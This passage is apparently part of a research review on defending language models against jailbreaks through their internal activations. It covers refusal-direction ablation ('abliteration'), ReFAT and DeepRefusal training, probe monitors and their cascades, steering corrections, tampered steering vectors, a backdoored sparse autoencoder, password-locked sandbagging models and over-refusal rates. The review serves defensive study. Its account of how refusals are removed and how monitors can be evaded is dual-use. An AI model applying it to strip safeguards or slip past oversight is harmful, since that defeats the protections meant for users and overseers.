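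Rerouting has also withstood fixed activation edits in models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such edit recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model but −11% in a rerouted one, meaning that it made performance slightly worse. Later layers apply the rerouting again on every run, which undoes an edit made earlier in the network. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% in the rerouted model. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, however, brief retraining restored most of what a rerouted model had seemed to forget, so resistance to retraining evidently depends on the model and the task.

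### Random ablation during training

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, ablates one fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse. It also trains the model to recover when the opening of a harmful reply is already in place. They tested each part separately in Llama-3 8B:

| Training | Suffix | Request disguised as code | Fixed reply opening | Ablation |
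|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| With harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| With random ablation | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| With both | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training with random ablation alone made the model immune to ablation and nearly immune to the code attack, but did nothing against a fixed reply opening and little against suffixes. Repairing the internal weakness therefore left a prompt weakness in place. The result for fixed reply openings agrees with the earlier steering experiment. That attack seems to bypass the refusal direction, so training a model to refuse without the direction gives no protection against it.

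The suffix column is harder to explain. Each part of the training alone reduced attack success only to 50%, while together they reduced it to 2%. Perhaps a suffix can succeed either by lowering the refusal signal before the reply or by forcing a compliant opening, so blocking one still leaves the other. The suffix tests used at most 100 requests, but the difference between 50% and 2% is far too large to be due to chance.

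Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of ablation. They chose each layer with probability p, and each token within a chosen layer with the same probability, so p = 0.5 ablates about a quarter of all positions. Raising p from 0 to 0.3 cut the success rate of the suffix attack from 50% to 22% and that of the code attack from 46.7% to 0.8%, but full ablation still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Resistance to full ablation appeared only at p = 0.5. Light ablation probably leaves enough of the refusal signal elsewhere for the model to rebuild it, which would help against prompts but not against an attacker who removes the signal everywhere.

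The trained Llama also withstood attacks that used differently constructed refusal directions, including the independent ones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. But even after training, ablation worked 36.9% of the time in Llama-2, and disguising requests as code worked 73.5% of the time in Mistral.

When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time, which conflicts with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported. Xie and colleagues say the recomputed directions were unstable. However, this variant also failed against fixed reply openings 76.2% of the time, about as often as the models that had never trained on those openings. The two versions may therefore have differed in more than the direction, so the result is weak evidence against recomputing.

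### Other languages, slang and code

Yu and colleagues found that many of the suffixes that still jailbroke their ReFAT-trained Llama led it to reply in another language, such as Italian, or in slang. They had computed the refusal direction from plain English instructions, and suggest using more varied ones. Later results for other languages are more encouraging. Xie and colleagues used 440 harmful requests that a benchmark provides in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Training with random ablation and harmful openings reduced attack success rates from 20–29% to below 1% on Llama-3, and from 9–57% to 3–6% on Mistral, with no training data in those languages.

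Code remains a problem for most methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, compared five kinds of latent training on three models. They scored each reply for how much harmful help it gave, from 0 to 100. These are average scores for Qwen2.5 7B, with the share of innocent but dangerous-sounding requests that each version refused:

| Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Other languages | Code | Innocent requests refused |
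|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 18.1% |
| Target-free training | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

Chen and colleagues blame narrow training. A perturbation aimed at one harmful reply, or at removing one direction, mostly makes a model comply in a direct way, so the model never practises refusing in other styles. Their own method learns 64 perturbations at once and has no target reply. It adds each perturbation v at an early layer and measures the average shift c that it causes at a later layer. It then chooses the perturbations to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix

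C = [c₁, c₂, …, c₆₄].

Maximising the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, favours shifts that are both large and different from each other. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. Before this optimisation, the perturbations rarely stopped the model from refusing. Afterwards, some led it to give harmful replies as code, and others as role-play or text in other languages.

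In a further experiment, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 perturbations protected the model as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted perturbation. This supports the idea that variety matters more than number. It also weakens the case for one shared direction, because if every jailbreak lowered the same refusal signal, a model that could refuse without that signal should have resisted the code attack too.

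In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead narrowed the perturbation. They removed only the entries of the refusal direction that varied least between pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Choosing individual entries is questionable in the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, no single entry there has special status.

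### Repeated and adaptive attacks

A suffix search adapts to the model it attacks, but it usually optimises the same objective whatever the defence. A determined attacker would study the defence too. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) and other papers have shown that attackers can defeat several latent-space defences by optimising against them.

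*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* reports the most careful adaptive ablation test of ReFAT so far, on Llama 3.2 1B. The test measured how many directions had to be removed before the model clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. The number was 4 for the original model, 9 after one pass through the ReFAT training data, and 12 after three. But the ReFAT models also refused 21% to 24% of harmless requests before any attack, compared with 7.8% for the original, and a model that refuses more requests of every kind will naturally need more directions removed to fall below 30%.

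Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones gives a fairer measure. With a single direction optimised for removal from each model, the difference was 42 points for ReFAT and 48 for the original, so ReFAT had no advantage. With 16 directions, it was 49 points for ReFAT and 24 for the original. ReFAT seems to make refusal harder to remove completely, but an attacker who picks a single direction well can still weaken it considerably.

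Representation matching, the study's own method, trains a model to give harmful and harmless requests the same average activation. When the search left out the last fifth of the layers, as is standard, this training raised the number of directions the attack needed from 4 to 11. When the search covered every layer, the trained model fell below 30% after 3 directions, while the original never clearly did so within 20. The training had apparently moved refusal information into layers that the standard attack doesn't search. A developer who tested only that attack would have concluded that the training worked.

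### Over-refusal, lost ability and compute

Over-refusal is the most consistent drawback. In Llama-3 8B, Chen and colleagues found that the share of innocent requests refused rose from 10% to 38% with latent adversarial training, 30% with ReFAT and 20% with their own method. In Mistral, the share rose only from 1% to between 4% and 5%. Yu and colleagues had reported no such increase for ReFAT in Llama, but their training data included 150 examples from the benchmark they used to measure over-refusal.

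A general rise in refusals can't explain most of ReFAT's protection of Llama. If the extra refusals had fallen evenly on all requests, they would have lowered attack scores by about 22%, but the suffix attack's score fell by 81%. The code attack's score fell by only 16%, so the extra refusals could account for all of that improvement.

The 1B study tried to remove this cost with distillation, which trains a model to keep the original's predictions. It compared four versions that shared the same refusal data:

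- Plain fine-tuning gave a model that refused 15.6% of harmless requests, and 98.0% of harmful ones after ablation of one direction.
- Distillation alone gave 18.2% and 50.0%.
- ReFAT's ablation alone gave 27.2% and 87.8%.
- Ablation with distillation gave 1.6% and 77.6%.

Only the combination kept the model both willing to answer harmless requests and hard to ablate, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.9% to 42.2%. Without distillation, ablation during training made the model less resistant than plain fine-tuning did. Each version comes from a single training run of a small model, so these differences may not hold for larger ones. They do show that a high refusal rate after an attack can come from something other than the defence.

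In larger models, the loss of ability depends on the test. Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score from 65.9% to 65.2%, and latent adversarial training lowered it to 63.8%. Xie and colleagues found that latent adversarial training caused a much bigger loss in school mathematics, from 75.4% to 60.4%, while their own method lowered the score to 72.4%. They also report a fall to 42.8% for rerouting, but they list the same mathematics and MMLU scores for rerouted Mistral, so one pair is probably a copying error.

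Assogba and colleagues found that rerouting almost eliminated fluency in three of four models. But they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where rerouting is expected to produce nonsense. The result is therefore weak evidence about fluency in ordinary conversation, although someone whose innocent question triggers the rerouting may get gibberish instead of an explanation.

Compute is no longer much of an obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT uses 1,700 times less compute than training on adversarial suffixes, but they count only forward passes. With backward passes included, ReFAT uses about 1,000 times less than suffix training and about 9 times less than latent adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' method takes 0.012 seconds per perturbation, against 0.24 for ReFAT and 0.85 for latent adversarial training, but a full set of 64 takes about 0.8 seconds and far more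 memory. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers further savings by updating fewer parameters. Xie and colleagues trained each of their models in about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

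## Run-time defences that read or correct activations

Hardening a model means retraining it, which often makes it refuse more innocent requests. Two other defences act while the model runs and don't change its weights. A monitor computes a score from the activations and, if the score is too high, blocks the reply or sends the conversation for a closer check. A correction changes the activations so that the model goes back to refusing. Some systems combine the two and correct the activations only when a monitor detects signs of an attack.

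Monitors and corrections both work only if attacks leave a recognisable trace in the activations. For a correction, the trace must also affect the outcome. Restoring the refusal signal stopped the four jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues tested, so a correction based on that signal could have blocked them. However, steering along the refusal direction had no effect on the jailbreak that supplies the opening of the reply. A monitor might still detect that one, because it can use any consistent difference from ordinary prompts. But if the difference is incidental to the attack, such as the style of a popular template, an attacker can reword the prompt to avoid detection without making the attack less effective. Interventions can help identify which parts of the trace are necessary for an attack to work.

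### Probes in production

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which turns the activation h at each token into a score,

score = w · h + b,

where training on labelled conversations sets w and b. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little work. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it takes about 4,096 multiplications per token, against roughly 8 billion for the model itself.

Anthropic uses probes to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 2025 safeguards used separate language models to classify prompts and replies. They required 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production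 traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

It also used about an eighth as much compute as a similar two-stage system without probes. In that older system, the first classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to the second, so it accounted for about 77% of the total. Even a first stage that used no compute would have cut the total only by a factor of 4.3. The rest of the saving must have come from the second stage, perhaps because the probe passed on fewer exchanges.

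Paid testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system with probes, and no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. This is encouraging, but skilled attackers may do better. Experts outside the bounty programme found such universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Comparisons between the systems rest on few successes. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the 2025 design and 2 in 226,000 queries to a newer design that reads prompt and reply together. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large in favour of the newer one would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

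Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them works better than using either alone. A likely reason is that a separate classifier has to decode disguised text by itself, whereas a probe reads the activations of a model that has to decode the text anyway to answer. Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Two disguises that had evaded the 2025 classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

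Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes classified prompts about as accurately as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

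Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags a prompt when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 40 tokens the average is 2, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, so the probe misses it. Using the highest single score avoids this dilution, but then one stray token among thousands can cause a false alarm. As a compromise, one probe by Kramár and colleagues uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Anthropic's probe also averages over a sliding window during training.

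Neither design solves the problem of adaptive attackers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probes are also only weak evidence that interventions and prompts exploit the same weakness, because building a probe does not involve testing causation.

### Single neurons as detectors

Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misuse. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons could replace probes. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate each one most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what the neuron adds to the output. In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on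 labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, so the neurons could also be used for corrections.

A neuron can have a clear effect on the output and still be a poor detector. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. A hacking detector based on this neuron would wrongly flag the text about the Gospel. Detecting harmful text is also easier than detecting a jailbreak, which may contain no openly harmful words.

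### Steering with autoencoder features

Assogba and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to choose a correction. They took harmful requests and placed each one, word for word, inside a jailbreak template. They then compared the features active on the request's own tokens with and without the template. Since the words are the same, the surrounding text must cause any difference. For each feature, they computed

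d = (mean strength in the plain request) − (mean strength on the same tokens in the jailbreak).

The researchers dropped features that differed in more than 95% of the pairs, because such features probably reflect the format of the templates. They then used a statistical test to keep those that shifted consistently in one direction, adjusting for testing tens of thousands of features at once. They ranked the remaining features by the median shift relative to its spread. At run time, they added back the average shift for the top features, multiplied by an adjustable strength. Making a model noticeably safer usually took tens to hundreds of features.

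The selection supports the idea that jailbreaks suppress signals that a harmful request normally produces. In Llama, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and 19 never fired there. It is much less clear what the features represent, since their automated labels include music artists and health-conscious drinks.

The researchers chose features using five template attacks and tested on those and seven others. The first number in each pair below is a safety score, where 100 means no reply was harmful. The second is the average of a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and a fluency rating. The three steering methods used the safest settings that lowered none of these three measures by more than 10 points.

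| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 / 74 | 56 / 84 | 68 / 84 | 53 / 85 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 60 / 75 | 64 / 84 | 77 / 84 | 64 / 85 |
| Steering, difference of means | 60 / 71 | 70 / 81 | 67 / 84 | 57 / 81 |
| Steering, rescaled activations | 56 / 73 | 61 / 83 | – | 69 / 82 |
| Steering, autoencoder features | 63 / 71 | 71 / 81 | 74 / 80 | 70 / 80 |
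| Rerouting | 83 / 35 | 87 / 37 | 74 / 84 | 86 / 51 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91 / 66 | 99 / 61 | 100 / 36 | 80 / 83 |

At these settings, autoencoder features worked clearly better than a plain difference of means in Llama and Qwen, slightly better in the small Gemma and no better in the large one. A reminder to behave responsibly, which needs no access to activations, made Llama safer than the features did and barely lowered the second score. In Qwen, latent adversarial training scored higher on both measures. Strengthening the feature intervention enough to raise safety to about 99 lowered the second score to between 22 and 37.

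Autoencoder features outperform the difference of means by a larger margin when the attack adapts. When another language model kept rewriting the requests, Llama's safety score without a defence was 17. Autoencoder features raised it to 32 when each measure could fall by up to 10 points, and to 67 when the limit was 25 points. The difference of means raised it to 18 under both limits.

OpenAI's moderation service, an ordinary filter that screened only the prompts, scored higher on safety than the features did at the 10-point limit, in all four models and against both the fixed and the adaptive attacks. At the 25-point limit, the features did better against the adaptive attack in three of the four models. The comparison favours the filter, because Assogba and colleagues gave it the undefended model's usefulness scores and so did not count any harmless prompts it blocked.

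Once the features and the strength are fixed, the autoencoder turns out to be unnecessary at run time. Its decoder is linear apart from a constant, so the whole correction reduces to

h′ = h + v,

with the same v for every token. Running it this way makes the step 13 to 29 times faster. It also means that the defence is ordinary steering, applied to harmless conversations as much as to attacks. This probably explains why its main cost is poorer instruction-following. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model elaborate instructions, and a vector that makes it less obedient to those may make it less obedient in general.

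### Corrections that switch on when needed

A correction that acts only on suspicious prompts should do less damage. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested this on jailbreaks that had actually drawn harmful answers from the model in question. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, which either kept the form of the request or reused its alarming words. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how often each version refused:

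| Steering towards refusal | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 3% | – |
| Always on | 88% | 52% | −6.2 |
| On when activations match a pattern | 82% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Strength set by a harmfulness signal | 89% | 35% | −5.8 |
| Trained to leave harmless prompts alone | 88% | 26% | −2.5 |

Making the correction conditional nearly halved the refusals of harmless neighbours, but the model still refused more than a quarter of them. In the pattern-matching version, almost none of this problem showed up in the knowledge test. Ordinary users would see far fewer mistaken refusals, because these harmless prompts are deliberately close to an attack. The trade-off also varies by model. In Qwen2.5 3B, the method in the last row refused 93% of the harmful prompts and 6% of the harmless ones, but lowered the MMLU score by 4.9 points.

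Interference between features helps explain such side effects. Changing an activation from h to x changes the readout of every feature direction f that overlaps with the change. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as

average over other features of (f · (x − h))².

Many activations have the same alignment with the steering direction, and Nguyen and colleagues' method picks the one with the least estimated damage. It estimates damage from how activations vary on general text, so it avoids directions that the model uses heavily. In Qwen2.5 14B, estimated damage correlated with lower accuracy on each of six tests, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The method can help attackers as well as defenders, because anyone who wants to remove refusal also prefers a model that otherwise works normally. Nguyen and colleagues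 themselves report steering success as an attack success rate.

### Prompts that weaken steering

An attacker who can't change the correction can still alter the input text, and so change the activations the correction is applied to. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested whether steering still works on altered text. It covered three attack strategies, four ways of computing the steering vector, and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Directional robustness, which concerns whether steering still pushes the model the intended way, fell by up to 64%. Steering became weaker on nearly every input where it had worked before. The best layer for steering also moved by up to 17 positions, so a layer chosen using clean text may be a poor choice for text under attack.

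Computing the vectors from altered text restored some of the effect for two of the four methods in the medium-sized and large models, but finding the new best layer didn't help. Le and Le conclude that the fragility is structural, which fits the fact that it appeared with all four methods. But they steered models towards personas and did not test refusal, so the drop may be a different size for jailbreak defences.

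The kind of correction probably matters. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the refusal signal, so a prompt that lowers the signal far enough still gets an answer. Resetting the signal to its normal value, as Yu and colleagues did, would restore it however far the prompt had lowered it.

### Tampering before download

Developers often share steering vectors and autoencoders, and someone can tamper with these files before others download them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that slight changes to the example texts used to make a vector can cause it to weaken refusal while still having its advertised effect, such as changing the language or format of replies. In two families of open models, the altered vectors led to compliance with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than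 with unaltered vectors at the same strength.

Recomputing the vector from the published texts doesn't reveal the tampering, because the tampering is in the texts themselves. Neither does testing the vector on harmless prompts. Removing the vector's component along the refusal direction undid about 82% of the added harm. When Li and colleagues did the same to ordinary steering vectors, most of the effect on jailbreaks remained. This difference is expected, because the tampering deliberately targeted that direction. Removing this component might not undo tampering aimed at another refusal direction, so users should also test the steered model on harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

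Autoencoders carry a similar risk if their output replaces the model's own activations. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* demonstrates this with a modified autoencoder that made models insert a harmless line of code into their programs, in some versions only when a cue appeared in the prompt. The modification changed only the decoder, which turns features back into activations, so the encoder still produced the same features from any given activation. Several standard measures of autoencoder quality changed little, even in cases where the hidden behaviour was strong.

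Users therefore need to test the complete model with the autoencoder in place, although these tests can miss a cue that nobody tries. An autoencoder that only reads activations can't change the output in this way, but one designed to mislead could still make a monitor miss things. Assogba and colleagues' shortcut also reduces the risk, because a single fixed vector has much less room for hidden conditional behaviour than a whole decoder.

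### When a defence gives attackers something new

A monitor adds protection most reliably when it can block a reply but cannot exempt one from other checks. In a cascade, the probe can exempt a conversation, because the stronger classifier runs only on those the probe flags. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade stops 85.5%. Blocking whenever either one flags a conversation would stop 99.5% if their mistakes were independent, but it would cause more false alarms and require running the classifier on every conversation. A developer who chooses a cascade to save money therefore gives attackers a reason to target the probe.

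How well these defences work depends even more on the attacker's access. An attacker who can only send prompts learns little more about the monitor than whether it blocked a request. An attacker with the probe's weights can optimise a prompt against it directly, as Bailey and colleagues did with several internal defences. If the model is open, whoever runs it can leave out the monitor or the correction, so they don't need to optimise a prompt at all.

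Corrections are harder to justify than monitors. They change the model's behaviour for legitimate users, prompts can weaken them, and they may depend on files from unknown third parties. If a monitor detects an attack with high confidence, the system can return a standard refusal without steering. Steering is more useful when the monitor's result is uncertain, because a small push towards refusal makes refusal more likely without forcing it. But these uncertain cases include the harmless requests that look most like attacks, which steered models wrongly refuse most often.

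## Cases in which an internal finding led to an attack or a repair

Developers have used published research into model internals to build probes, corrections and training methods, and attackers can read the same papers. Two findings have a long enough history to show what each side did with them: the neurons that CLIP, a vision model, uses to recognise written words, and the refusal direction in chat models. Both led to attacks and repairs. Attackers seem to have gained most from the refusal direction, because anyone can edit a model they have downloaded, though many attackers could have removed refusals without it.

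### A vision model that reads

OpenAI announced CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, in January 2021. In March, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, one fires for a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another fires for piggy banks and for the text "$$$". The team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. Photographs of handwritten words often fool the model too, so the attack requires only pen and paper.

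The attack might have been found without studying the neurons that explain it. The paper's contribution notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. He suggested text-based attacks once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images. Anyone who noticed the same behaviour could have tried a misleading label without looking inside the model. The internal finding probably helped more with choosing the text, since it isn't obvious that dollar signs would make CLIP classify an image as a piggy bank.

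A repair based on the same kind of finding took four more years. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the attention heads that carry written words into CLIP's summary of a picture. They wrote wrong labels across ordinary pictures and trained probes at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They then gave each head a score,

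score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches,

added up over 10,000 pictures. Starting with the highest scores, they switched off each head whose removal made CLIP more accurate on mislabelled pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This disabled between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in five versions of CLIP.

Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 photographs with misleading handwritten notes, and by 9 to 31 points on a smaller set. It changed by less than 1 point on the ordinary pictures Hufe and colleagues had used as a check. They also repaired a medical model that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Written labels had lowered its accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.4%.

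The repaired models were 8 to 30 points less accurate at recognising words, which may not matter for classifying skin lesions but would matter for a system that has to read signs. Hufe and colleagues got better results with a defence that needs no knowledge of CLIP's internals. They ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. Average accuracy on artificially mislabelled pictures was 52.3% without a defence, 72.4% with the heads switched off and 76.8% with blurring. However, the heads only have to be switched off once, whereas blurring has to be repeated for every new picture.

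Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the text-reading heads without using labelled pictures. They split each head's output into features and compared the pictures that activate each one. A feature for cats responds to pictures that resemble each other, while a feature for a written word responds to pictures that may have nothing else in common. They switched off the heads that had mostly word features. In a conditional version, they switched off a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text.

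These are average accuracies over five versions of CLIP. The last three columns are sets of photographs with misleading notes.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by features | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
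| The same, conditional | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The learned prefix is a short addition to CLIP's text input, which its developers found by training, without analysing the model's internals. It did nearly as well as Dyslexify. It led by four points on the Disentangling set, but that set has only 180 pictures, so the lead amounts to about seven pictures per model. Knowing which heads read text therefore gave defenders a modest advantage at first, and a larger one once Liu and colleagues found a better way to choose the heads. Their repair also did some damage that the averages don't show. In the largest model, one version lowered the score on ordinary pictures by 2.9 points, and the conditional version reduced that loss to 0.4.

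Hufe and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the repair, arguing that written text can't be optimised with gradients. But an attacker could try many words, sizes and positions without gradients. Hufe and colleagues also warn that their results could help someone design images that draw the attention of these heads.

### Adversarial images as a test of explanations

Attacks can also help researchers check their understanding of a model. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made adversarial images by changing an image generator's internal representations instead of individual pixels. The resulting images contain features that a person can see and describe, whereas pixel attacks usually look like noise. They used these images to guess which features a classifier wrongly associates with a class, then tested their guesses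 by pasting one natural image into another and checking whether the classifier made the predicted mistake.

The pasting step matters because a generated image may fool the classifier through faint patterns rather than the object it appears to show. Nobody has optimised the pasted photograph against the classifier, so if it causes the predicted mistake, the association is probably real. The photograph is then also a working attack that requires no access to the model's internals. The handwritten labels likewise served as both a test and an attack for CLIP. At least for image models, a convincing test of an internal explanation is often also an attack, so it is hard to publish the test without publishing the attack.

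### Chat models with refusal removed

Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction in 2024. Ablating this direction in the activations can be temporary, but an equivalent edit to the weights is permanent, and anyone who downloads the edited file gets a model that rarely refuses. People who share such models call the edit abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) points out that it requires one graphics processor and, unlike earlier attacks, no training on harmful examples.

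Counts of altered models depend on the definition. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories there between January 2024 and March 2026. Only 3,471 held original altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer, and the rest held merged models and harmful datasets. The total includes models altered by fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how often people used the refusal direction. The copies make the models hard to withdraw, since deleting an original leaves its copies in other accounts.

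*Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison of altered versions of one Google model, reports about 2 million downloads for the most popular version, 36 times the 55,337 for the second most popular. The most popular version was also the most damaged. Its score on a school mathematics test had fallen by 20.9 points, and it complied with only 72% of harmful requests. The comparison attributes its popularity to publicity. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, explains that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the figures, while a large deployment may count as a single download.

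Safety researchers are among those who remove refusal from models. Young removed it from older and newer models to compare their resistance, and Siu and colleagues suppressed it to find out how capable a harmful agent would be. A refusal hides whether the model could have carried out the task, so evaluators have a good reason to remove it. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the website of a company that sells access to altered models, lists its intended customers as red teams (people who test systems by attacking them), trust and safety staff, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. This list is advertising and doesn't establish who buys the access.

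At the end of August, the company released a new model based on an open Chinese one. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026), a news report in Chinese, the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Critics quoted in the report object that an American company can sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. The US government's voluntary safety checks don't cover open models.

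10a Labs searched GitHub for applications built with altered models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document processing 16% each. 10a Labs classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious (designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud) and the rest as ambiguous. The applications had about 11,600 stars, which users give to projects they like. That is an average of seven each, so most have probably attracted little interest. But a search of public code misses private criminal tools and people who just chat with an altered model at home.

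So altered models are easy to get, and some people want them for harmful purposes, but none of these figures measures harm. A model's willingness to help also differs from its ability. Young cites a test in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. That model had little extra skill that refusal had kept it from using. Other models may have more, since the agents that Siu and colleagues tested could still carry out harmful tasks.

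### Defences built on the refusal direction

Defenders also used the published finding. ReFAT depends on it, because it trains a model to refuse while the model's refusal direction is missing. It is much less clear how many people benefit from such defences. If developers had widely adopted them, we would expect newer open models to resist the edit better than older ones.

Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. After edits based on the refusal direction, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. The increase was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in the OLMo pair. Even there, the results don't show whether the developer had used a defence, because a change of architecture could also weaken an edit.

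Attackers have also begun to use a newer kind of edit that doesn't require finding a direction. It adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much like harmless ones. With that edit, newer models refused anywhere from 26 points less to 34 points more than older ones. Young warns that defences that assume attackers will search for the direction may lose their value if attackers stop doing so. ReFAT is probably less exposed to this problem than a decoy, because it teaches the model another way to refuse instead of hiding the first, but nobody seems to have tested it against the newer edit.

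### The debate over publishing

Researchers were already arguing about whether to publish interpretability work before the refusal direction appeared, but in 2023 this was mostly because some worried that the work would speed up the development of more powerful AI. *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses a paper that helped start the argument. That paper describes H3, an architecture that some people saw as a product of interpretability research. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 essay that includes statements by several researchers, recommends showing work that could advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

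Nate Soares went further and would have liked a large research community whose members share results freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy, partly because researchers still understand models so poorly and the field needs more people. He thought researchers should worry more about which projects they choose than about which results they publish. Stephen Casper, who had worked on the feature-level images, likewise argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. In the discussion below the essay, one participant quoted an argument that secrecy is especially harmful for tools, because software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it.

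Attackers can also use some of these findings. The best argument that findings mainly help defenders is that defenders control training. A developer can change the weights, add a monitor and test the result before releasing the model, and a single repair then protects every user. An attacker has to work with the model as released. Keeping a finding secret would also withhold it from most defenders, since few of them work in the group that made it.

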